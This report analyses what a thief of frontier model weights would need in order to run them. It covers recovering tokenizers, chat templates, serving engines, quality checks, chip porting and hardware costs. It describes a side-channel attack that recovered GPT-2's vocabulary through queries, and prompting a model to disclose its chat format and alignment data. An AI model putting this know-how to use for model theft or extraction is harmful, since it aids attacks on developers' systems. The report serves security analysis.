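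Privacy researchers disagree on how well a shuffled table resists matching. *DeepInvert* (2026) calls shuffling alone limited protection because an attacker can often match the rows to a public model. Lin and colleagues found that an attacker who holds the original weights can easily undo the shuffle if little noise is added. But Kim and Kang's attacker, who had the weights of the adapted model, identified only 0.11% of tokens. That figure probably understates the danger, because Kim and Kang deliberately swapped tokens for close neighbours, the ones an attacker would confuse. None of these studies tested a thief with a stolen closed model, who has no public original to compare it with.

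Once the architecture works, such a thief can have the model generate unlimited text in the unknown code to learn which tokens tend to follow others, and can test any partial solution by checking whether it lowers the loss on real prose. But the thief would normally need a tokenizer to get the architecture working, so missing both is a much harder problem than missing only one.

A capable team would probably recover most common English tokens but have trouble with the rare ones, which matter more in other languages and technical work. Tokenizer transplantation could fill some of the gaps. Goddard and Neto's *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) introduced a way to give a model a new vocabulary without training. The method describes each missing token as a mixture of a few shared tokens in the donor model, then applies the same mixture to the receiving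 model's rows. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese language models, used this method to replace the 151,000-token vocabulary of three small Qwen3 models with one of 49,000. The models kept much of their performance on a harder set of tests and lost some on an easier set that depends more on fluent language. But the method needs tokens whose rows are already known, so it can't solve the cipher by itself.

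Teaching the model a new table is a poor alternative. Kim and Kang trained Llama 3 8B on text in a random code, and its average score over seven tests recovered to only 57% of the original, compared with 38% with no training on their own code. They give the training time for a model of about that size as 12 hours on four A100 chips. A longer run would presumably help but cost more.

### Which developers publish the table

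For many models, a thief doesn't need to recover the tokenizer. Open-weight releases include it, and Hayase and colleagues note that developers of closed models often publish theirs too, so that customers who pay by the token can estimate their costs. In 2024 the researchers could analyse the tokenizers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a version of Anthropic's Claude, and those of open-weight families such as Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma.

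OpenAI distributes its tables through tiktoken, a free program. The table for its open-weight gpt-oss models is called o200k_harmony. Google's public table is the one for Gemma, which would be an obvious first try on a stolen Gemini model. The 2024 analysis shows that one tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude models was available then, but not which table the 2026 models use. The tables for other companies' newest closed models may also differ from the public ones, because a developer can change the table with each new model.

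Trying the public tables takes almost no effort, and developers do reuse them. Hayase and colleagues found that the first 100,000 joins in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's. Meta added 27,744 more, mainly for other languages. Together with the 256 bytes, these make 128,000 tokens, and the remaining 256 rows of the embedding tensor are for special markers. If Meta had kept Llama 3's tokenizer secret, someone with the weights could probably have read the model's English output within minutes by trying OpenAI's public table.

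Outsiders can also extract a secret vocabulary through the developer's service. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how researchers recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary. They placed a fact at the start of a prompt, filled the space after it with copies of a pair of tokens, and asked about the fact. If the pair formed a single token, the filler was short enough to keep the fact within the model's context window, and the model answered correctly. This took about 820 million queries, or nine and a half days at 1,000 a second. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has about 16 times as many pairs as GPT-2's, so the same attack on a current service would be slow and very conspicuous. Services that report the token count of each request leak the same information more directly.

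### The message format of gpt-oss

To use the model as an assistant, a thief also needs the chat template. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the chat format of its gpt-oss models, shows how complex a modern template can be. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without harmony.

Every message in harmony has one of five roles. System messages carry basic settings, developer messages carry instructions and a list of tools, and user messages carry the user's words. Assistant messages carry what the model writes, and tool messages carry results from programs. If instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritize them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The model's messages also have a channel, which is "analysis" for reasoning, "final" for the answer and "commentary" for most tool requests. Harmony uses seven special tokens to mark this structure.

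| Token number | Function |
|---|---|
| 200006 | Opens a message; the role follows |
| 200005 | Introduces the channel |
| 200008 | Separates this header from the content |
| 200007 | Ends a message |
| 200003 | Introduces the data type of a tool request |
| 200012 | Ends a tool request; inference must stop |
| 200002 | Ends the whole answer; inference must stop |

If a user asks for 2 + 2, the software writes the opening marker, the word "user", the separator, the question and the end marker. It then opens an assistant message and leaves it unfinished. The model selects the analysis channel, writes a line of reasoning and ends the message. It then opens a second message in the final channel, writes "2 + 2 = 4" and produces token 200002.

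When a user asks about the weather, the model reasons first, then addresses a message in the commentary channel to a weather function, with "San Francisco" as the location, and ends it with token 200012. The software stops the model there, runs the function and returns the result as a tool message. It must also pass back the reasoning that led to the request, because the model is still using it to work out an answer. Once the model has given a final answer, the software should remove the old reasoning from the conversation and replace token 200002 with 200007 in the stored copy. The surrounding software has to implement these rules, which aren't contained in the weights.

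### What a wrong format costs

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that host the models, says wrongly formatted prompts can cause "cascading generation issues" and will at least make tool use worse. If the software doesn't recognise token 200012 as a signal to stop, for instance, the model may make up the weather report its tool call was meant to fetch.

This is a developer's advice, not a measurement, and one recent measurement is evidence against it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared six models, including LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, on 200 mathematics questions with and without their own chat templates. The template lowered accuracy on all six, usually substantially. Each prompt included a worked example, which may have been enough to show the models what to do without a template.

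The two are compatible, because a mathematics question needs one answer and no tools. A thief who wants answers to single questions may lose nothing by ignoring the template, and could even gain, but one who wants a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool requests depends on the markers at every step.

### How a model gives away its own format

The markers are ordinary entries in the token table, and during post-training the model learned which of them follow which. It can therefore reproduce much of the format when it generates freely. *Magpie* (2024) used this ability to produce training data from the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B. Given only the markers that open a user's message, the model wrote a plausible user question. It then answered the question, and repeating this produced enough question-answer pairs to train other models.

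Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, checked whether such questions come from the training data. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and compared a million samples generated by the 13-billion-weight version with the 939,000 examples in the first stage of its post-training. One sample repeated a training question about $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$, with the same answer but different wrong options. Comparing the texts letter by letter missed most such cases, and comparing them by meaning found at least ten times as many, by a conservative estimate.

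Barbero and colleagues point out that their method doesn't immediately work on closed models, because the developer's server applies the chat template and users can't change it. Theft removes that protection, since whoever runs the weights also controls the input.

Both experiments began with a known template, but a thief might first have to find the opening marker, which is probably the easy part. In gpt-oss the markers sit together just above token number 200,000, after the ordinary vocabulary, and the model has to write most of them in every answer. From where they occur, a thief could soon tell which one ends an answer and which one introduces a channel. The channel names are plain English words.

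*Magpie* shows that a model can produce the user's side of a conversation, but it is less certain to produce the parts that software normally writes, such as the system message and tool list, or to get them right. Harmony uses a notation based on the programming language TypeScript for tool definitions, and OpenAI says that following it closely makes tool requests more accurate. A thief with a different closed model could try common notations and keep whichever led to the fewest failed requests.

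The reasoning effort setting would be harder to get right. In gpt-oss it is one line of the system message, "Reasoning: high", and the model defaults to medium without it. Another developer might use a number, a special token or a limit in the serving software. At its default setting, a model gives sensible answers that don't reveal that a higher setting exists. The thief's only clue might be that the model scores below the developer's published results, which a fault in the architecture would also cause.

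## Serving software and the skill of running it correctly

If a model scores below its developer's published results, the fault may also be in the inference engine, the program that runs it. A thief doesn't need to write one, since vLLM and SGLang are free. But a frontier model is too large for one chip, so the engine has to split the model and the work across several chips, and mistakes in the split can be as hard to notice as a wrong constant in the architecture.

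### How an engine spreads one model over many chips

The simplest method, tensor parallelism, cuts each tensor into slices and gives each chip one slice. A tensor of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, split among eight chips, becomes eight tensors of 4,096 by 1,792. Each chip multiplies the token's list of numbers by its slice, and the chips combine their results. They do this in every layer, so the links between them have to be fast. The slices can also get too thin. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a report by the SGLang team, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose ordinary layers have an inner width of 18,432. Splitting that width among 32 chips leaves 576 numbers per chip, which don't divide evenly into the blocks of 128 that suit Nvidia's chips.

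The engine handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the chips busy calculating. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chips must load the weights from memory again for every token. At two bytes per weight, generating one user's token takes about one arithmetic operation per byte loaded. Nvidia's H100 chip could perform nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to load that byte, so loading is the slow part. The engine therefore batches many users' tokens together and uses each loaded weight for all of them.

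The KV cache limits the batch size. For each token, Llama 3 8B stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each of its 32 layers, which takes 131 kilobytes. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes just over a gigabyte, so fifteen of them need as much memory as the model. The engine frees this memory when a user leaves and reuses stored results when two prompts start the same way. On one day in February 2025, 56.3% of the 608 billion input tokens sent to DeepSeek's service were already in storage, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

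A mixture of experts needs much larger batches, because each expert sees only some of the tokens:

$$\text{average tokens per expert} = \frac{B\,k}{E}$$

Here $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ the number of experts each token uses and $E$ the number of experts in the layer. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so a batch of 256 tokens gives each expert eight tokens on average. Expert parallelism raises this average by placing different experts on different chips and pooling the users of all the chips. If 72 chips serve 256 users each, every expert gets 576 tokens on average. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) shows that pooling can make the experts as efficient as ordinary layers. The main constraints are then the links between chips and how evenly the work is divided.

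The work is rarely even across the chips because a few experts get most of the tokens, and all the chips have to wait for the busiest one. If that chip has twice the average load, half of the group's capacity is wasted. DeepSeek wrote a program that reduces this waste by copying the most heavily used experts onto several chips. In the SGLang team's tests, it made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decode 2.54 times as fast. The program needs statistics on which experts real users' requests activate, but anyone running the model can record those.

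Both public engines now offer these functions. vLLM has adopted DeepSeek's balancing method and can process half of a batch while the other half waits for data from other chips. Its developers report 2,200 tokens per second for each H200, a successor to the H100. SGLang's *Multi-Node Deployment* explains how to run DeepSeek and Kimi K2 across several servers. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two newer ways to even out the load, one of which solves a small optimization problem to divide tokens among the copies of an expert.

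### How quickly outsiders rebuilt DeepSeek's system

DeepSeek published the design of its serving system at the end of February 2025, about two months after releasing the model. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company reported that each server of eight H800 chips processed 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached tokens, or produced 14,800 output tokens per second. No public serving engine came close to these speeds at the time.

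On 5 May, about nine weeks later, the SGLang team announced that it had nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput on 12 rented servers with a total of 96 H100 chips. This is the best available test of how fast outsiders can rebuild such a system. The table gives tokens per second per server. DeepSeek's profile is its published recording of the system running under controlled conditions.

| | DeepSeek's live service | DeepSeek's profile | SGLang as run | SGLang with simulated improvements |
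|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (without stored tokens) | 32,206 | 62,713 | 50,302 | 59,337 |
| Output | 14,800 | 18,598 | 22,282 | 17,373 |

SGLang's output of 22,282 was measured with prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's live service averaged nearly 5,000. A fairer comparison is SGLang's 17,373 against DeepSeek's 18,598, a gap of 6.6%. For input, SGLang was 20% slower than DeepSeek's profile as run, and would have been about 5% slower with perfectly balanced experts.

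Even these comparisons favour SGLang a little. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links made for the Chinese market. The figure of 17,373 also comes from a test that only simulated multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. The team assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right and added dummy calculations to imitate the extra work. SGLang was also noticeably slower for each user, at about ten tokens per second compared with DeepSeek's 20 to 22.

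A thief might need more than nine weeks. DeepSeek had already released its programs for moving tokens between chips, doing the experts' arithmetic and balancing load, and SGLang already had part of the remaining design. The team lists 29 code changes and thanks engineers from Nvidia, LinkedIn and several other groups. The public engines now include some of this work, which a thief could reuse. But someone would have to write the parts for any new architecture without help from the developer or public collaborators.

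In the same experiment, ordinary tensor parallelism on the same chips produced about a fifth as much output. A drop that large would be ruinous for a company selling answers to the public, but it would hardly matter to a small group of thieves asking a few hundred questions a day.

The open-source developers needed less time for later models. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes using the same method to run Kimi K2 on 128 H200 chips by July. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that vLLM and SGLang supported DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's chips from the day it came out in 2026, and that most of the published set-ups worked without major problems. Such speed is easier when a developer wants outsiders to succeed, as Moonshot does when it gives hosting companies early access to its models for testing.

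### Different results from the same weights

Speed is easy to measure, but a fast engine can still give worse answers. Moonshot AI noticed this with Kimi K2, which many companies host. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) calls the model's performance "inconsistent across API vendors". Moonshot's verifier sends each host a fixed set of conversations with tools available. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains, it then compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service, in particular how each answer ended and what tool requests it contained.

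vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells what happened when an engineer ran this test on vLLM with the published weights. In 4,000 conversations, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool requests, all valid. The engineer's copy made 248, of which 218 were valid. He found three causes, none of them in the weights or the model's arithmetic:

- vLLM left out the markers that open the assistant's message. Its developers had made it ignore settings that a template doesn't explicitly declare, as a security measure, and Kimi's template hadn't declared this one. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text.
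- When an earlier message had no text, vLLM turned the empty space into a list, and the template wrote the list's code into the prompt.
- The model sometimes gave a tool request a wrongly formatted label, which vLLM's reader couldn't handle. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old labels in the conversation before the model sees them.

After the fixes, vLLM produced 1,007 valid requests according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text. More than 300 others were invalid, often because the model called an unavailable tool. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the names of available tools. The label rewriting and the Enforcer were both part of Moonshot's server and were not included in the download. The engineer learned about them from Moonshot's staff, who also corrected the template. A thief would have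 to discover them without that help or steal the serving code too.

Moonshot AI expanded the check when it released Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six tests, which cover sampling settings, reading text in images, questions about images, competition mathematics, tool requests and repairing software. Moonshot included the mathematics test because its long answers reveal faults in the KV cache and losses from compressed weights that short tests miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers. Many of the odd scores that prompted the tests came from wrong sampling settings, but after dealing with those, Moonshot still found widespread differences between its service and others'. It concludes that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must be open too.

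The same model can score much lower on one host than on another. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which ran the same mathematics competition 32 times on each host of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, 36.7%. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Amazon's fell to 80% in the updated results that Willison added on 20 August.

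The differences persisted a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) now runs each model on its own servers and compares commercial hosts with that reference on tool use, difficult science questions and long documents. Some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference. Some GLM-5.2 hosts cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and the worst got half the reference score or less on the science questions. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro hosts matched the reference. Newer figures in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put 15 hosts between 78% and 104% of the reference, with ten at 97% or more.

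Commercial hosts sometimes accept lower quality to save money, so a low score is not always a mistake. Still, the results suggest that a competent team can usually run a published model properly. The reference setup for all three models in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* is the public version of SGLang on one server with eight B200 chips, configured according to the developers' instructions. A thief would lack those instructions unless they came with the weights.

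### Three faults at Anthropic

Even the company that trained a model can run it badly without knowing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users between August and early September of that year.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

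The second came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave nonsensical tokens a high probability, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. Anthropic removed the setting after eight days.

The third bug was the hardest to find. To choose the next token, the engine looks for the most probable ones, and on TPUs the probabilities are spread over many chips. The model calculated them in 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler, which translates code for the chip, had converted some steps to 32-bit. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the engine sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. With certain batch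 sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The error could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's tests did not catch any of this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. A growing number of user complaints prompted the investigation. Anthropic serves millions of users, while a thief who gives the model to a few dozen analysts would get far fewer complaints and would have no period when the model worked properly to compare them with.

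### Checking a stolen model against the original

If the stolen model is on public sale, the thief can check their copy by sending the same questions to the developer's service and comparing the answers, as Moonshot's verifier does. This would quickly reveal a fault like the one that left vLLM with 218 valid tool requests instead of 1,286. Moonshot's test used 4,000 conversations, a tiny amount of traffic for a large service.

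Small losses take much more effort, because language models choose tokens partly at random. Suppose the original answers a share $p_1$ of the questions correctly and the thief's copy a share $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of answers needed from each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

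Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 700 answers from each model, and detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes nearly 15,000. The thief would also need the right questions, because no number of short ones would have exposed DeepSeek's faulty indexer.

A public service also differs from the bare model. The developer adds its own system prompt, may hide the reasoning and may block some requests, so the thief can't tell what causes a mismatch between the service and the stolen copy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that when Claude Code users complained again in spring 2026, the company could immediately confirm that its inference layer was unaffected, and it traced the problem to changes in its products. A thief can't inspect the developer's side this way. If the model was stolen before its release, there is no public service to compare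 it with.

A thief who gets 90% of the original model's performance has still stolen most of its value. The missing 10% matters more to a government that wants to know what the model can do at its best.

### Moving a model to other chips

The weights are numbers and will load on any chip with enough memory, but the fast parts of an inference engine are much less portable. They are kernels, small programs written for a particular kind of chip. A model designed for one kind of chip may also use number formats or ways of dividing tensors that suit another kind poorly.

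Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and says that each needs its own optimizations and that any change needs careful checking on all of them. Someone who stole Claude's weights and the serving code for Nvidia chips would have little to port. A model that runs only on TPUs or Trainium would be harder to move to Nvidia chips, because the thief would have to rewrite its kernels, although the original code would still describe the calculation exactly. JAX, a Google system in which developers often write TPU software, can make porting easier because it also runs on Nvidia chips, but the software would run slowly where the original relied on special TPU kernels.

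Serving software has moved quickly between generations of Nvidia chips. SGLang first supported only the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Six weeks after the May 2025 report, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 7,583 output tokens per second per chip on the newer Blackwell generation, 2.7 times the earlier speed.

Moving to a weaker chip takes more adaptation. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, does 8-bit arithmetic at only 15% of the H800's speed. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group reorganized the way it served DeepSeek-R1 to work around this weakness and reached 5,700 output tokens per second per server. The H20 also lacks built-in 4-bit arithmetic, which was a problem for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that DeepSeek released in both 4-bit and 8-bit form. LMSYS's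 *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) presents a version for the H20 that keeps the weights in 4 bits but calculates in 8, and includes a separate test of its accuracy.

Such a test is worth running. The blogger Nils Durner ran security evaluations of the small gpt-oss-20b model on a consumer Nvidia card with one program and on an H100 with vLLM, and the results sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more. He had changed both the chip and the software, so either could have caused the difference.

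Huawei's chips would require a bigger change, because they can't run code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Attention, the experts' arithmetic and the communication between chips would all need Huawei versions, and each could contain an error like the one in Google's compiler. How quickly vLLM and SGLang supported DeepSeek V4 Pro on CUDA is therefore a poor guide to how long a Huawei version of a stolen American model would take. A Chinese government project could, however, ask Huawei's engineers for help and reuse kernels written for Chinese open-weight models wherever the stolen model's architecture resembled theirs. AI models that write good serving code may also shorten the work.

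### What Linwei Ding took from Google

At least one thief took this kind of knowledge without taking any weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The documents described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them to train and serve large models, and a custom network card.

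Ding was founding a company in China at the time. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents on Google's ten-thousand-chip platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.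 The usual range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge thought that too lenient. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is good evidence that infrastructure knowledge is a target and that Ding expected investors to pay for it, but it does little to show that stolen documents are enough to reproduce the infrastructure. According to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The prosecutors' account describes plans and pitches for a supercomputer, not a working one. Ding also had several years of experience as an engineer at Google, which the files could not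 contain.

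## Chips, memory and power for one copy and for many

Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a thief has to buy or rent the chips that hold the model. The memory they need depends on the number of weights and on how much text the model is working with:

$$\text{memory} = N b + U T c$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ the bytes per weight, $U$ the number of simultaneous conversations, $T$ the number of tokens in each, and $c$ the bytes of KV cache per token.

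Developers of closed models don't disclose $N$, so the best worked example is a large open-weight model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

### Fitting one copy

At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1.128 terabytes of fast memory, so the weights fit, but the remaining 78 gigabytes are too little in practice. At Llama 3 8B's 131 kilobytes per token, they would hold about 595,000 tokens of KV cache, while Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens in one conversation. The engine also needs working space. A guide from Spheron, which rents out chips, describes a setup for the smaller Mistral Large 3 that holds back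 12% of the memory. Holding back the same share here would leave 993 gigabytes, which is less than Mistral Large 4's weights need. A thief would need a second server, newer chips with more memory, or a compressed copy of the model.

The 4-bit file is about 610 gigabytes, and Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run it, according to Lautier in *Mistral Large 4*. Halving the bits should have halved the file to 525 gigabytes, but its size works out at 4.65 bits per weight. Formats of this kind also store scale factors, which restore each small group of weights to its proper range, and developers often keep the most sensitive tensors at higher precision.

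Unsloth has compressed the model much further, to between 302 and 378 gigabytes at 2 bits and 233 gigabytes at 1 bit. Lautier points out that the 2-bit files would fit in a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, but that nobody has published a measurement of how much quality they lose. Hardware may therefore be no obstacle for a thief with one harmful project, provided the degraded model can still do the job.

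The leading closed models could be several times larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, according to Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF*. The table assumes closed models have between one and ten trillion weights, though the upper figure is a guess. Each server has eight H200s, with 12% of its memory reserved, and the 4-bit sizes use Mistral's 4.65 bits per weight.

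| Weights | Size at 8 bits | Servers | Size at 4 bits | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion (Mistral Large 4) | 1.05 TB | 2 | 0.61 TB | 1 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 2.8 TB | 3 | 1.6 TB | 2 |
| 10 trillion (assumed) | 10 TB | 11 | 5.8 TB | 6 |

This section assumes that a rented H200 costs $3 an hour. At that price, running one 4-bit copy costs between $24 and $144 an hour, which almost any organised group could afford for a few weeks.

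### How fast one copy can answer

The chips must read every active weight from memory to produce each token, so memory bandwidth, the number of bytes they can read per second, sets a limit on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second for one user} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active weights} \times \text{bytes per weight}}$$

An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, so eight of them read 38.4 terabytes per second. At 8 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 has 52 gigabytes of active weights, which gives a ceiling of 738 tokens per second. At 4.65 bits per weight, the ceiling is about 1,270 tokens per second.

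Serving several users lowers the speed for each, because their tokens need different experts. According to news.at, Mistral Large 4 sends each token to four of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the choices were random, the share of the 128 that a round of $B$ tokens needs would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{4}{128}\right)^{B}$$

For the 4-bit copy on one server, this gives the following limits.

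| Users at once | Experts needed | Weights read per round | Limit per user (tokens/s) | Limit for the server (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30 GB | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 27% | 174 GB | 220 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 96% | 585 GB | 66 | 6,600 |

The server produces about five times as many tokens for a hundred users as for one, so a thief using it alone would pay about five times as much per token.

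Real speeds are well below these limits. The chips must also read the KV cache and exchange results in every layer, and the H200 has no built-in 4-bit arithmetic, so it must convert the weights as it computes. Epoch AI found that measured throughput for Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300, a more recent chip, was about half the calculated figure, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report.

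### Ten thousand agents

A company or government with a stolen model might run it as thousands of agents, each writing code or searching documents nonstop. Suppose it runs 10,000 copies of a 4-bit Mistral Large 4 agent on H200 servers, at half the calculated speed and with 131 kilobytes of KV cache per token. The cache figure is a rough stand-in because Mistral's page doesn't give the actual size. A large model could need much more, or less if its designers compressed the cache.

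Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power at the end of 2025 for computing equal to 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Researchers convert other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The H200 has the same peak, so it counts as one.

| | 50,000 tokens of context per agent | 262,000 tokens of context per agent |
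|---|---|---|
| Agents per server | 58 | 11 |
| H200 chips | 1,384 | 7,280 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 21 | 34 |
| Power | 1.5 MW | 8.1 MW |
| Rent per year | $36 million | $191 million |

Context length matters most here, because the KV cache fills the servers' memory long before the calculations use up their processing capacity. Epoch AI uses 262,000 tokens as its standard context length for agent work.

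Mistral's own prices provide a check on the cheaper case. The company charges $0.70 per million input tokens, or $0.07 if they are already in its cache, and $2.10 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent rereads 50,000 cached tokens, takes in 500 new ones and writes 500 at each step. Each step then costs about half a cent, 71% of it for the cached text. If each agent writes 21 tokens per second, 10,000 agents would cost about $65 million a year. That is nearly twice the rental estimate but the same order of magnitude, and list prices may include a profit or a subsidy.

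Newer chips need far less power for the same work. NVIDIA claims that its GB200 system runs Mistral Large 3 at more than five million tokens per second per megawatt, at 40 tokens per second per user. At that rate, 10,000 agents would draw only 80 kilowatts. This is the seller's best case, and agents with long contexts would get far fewer tokens per second from the same machines. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that one GB300 does as much agent work as eight H200s, which would reduce the 7,280 chips in the long-context case to 910.

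A closed model with ten times the active weights and ten times the cache would need roughly ten times the hardware. On H200s, that would take up to 81 megawatts and $1.9 billion a year. This is beyond most criminal groups, but a large state could pay for it, and 81 megawatts is only about 4% of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Who can rent the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of global AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Some of them rent out chips, as do many smaller companies. A thief can rent one or two servers with little more than a customer account. Downloading the 675 gigabytes of Mistral Large 3 takes one to two hours, according to Spheron's guide.

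American export rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but they don't stop them from renting the same chips abroad. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and global problems, describes several such arrangements. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and carry it home. The short-context case above needs only 173 servers, and the weights of a trillion-weight model fit on a single drive.

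Cloud companies share so little information that nobody outside them seems to know how much US cloud compute China rents. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is unrealistic because it is nearly half of the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022.

A large renter depends on a supplier who can cut it off, and supply is tight. Amazon says it can't meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours. A thief could find 8 chips to rent in an afternoon, but renting 7,280 would require a contract, and the provider is likely to ask what such a large customer is doing with them.

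### Does the cost of running a model protect it?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks running costs could make theft less attractive. His 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, starts from the premise that a model performs better when it does more computing on each request, as OpenAI's o1 did on hard mathematics. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

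Ord's argument also requires that developers put most of their additional computing into answering users instead of into training. He leaves this open, and the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. This shift fits Ord's argument, but about half of the computing still went into research, and a thief who stole the weights would get some of the results. Developers can also have a model think for a long time, then train a new model to reach the same answers quickly. The new model's weights then capture the benefit of the extra inference, which makes them more valuable to steal. Ord describes this method but notes that nobody had yet shown it working on a large scale for language models.

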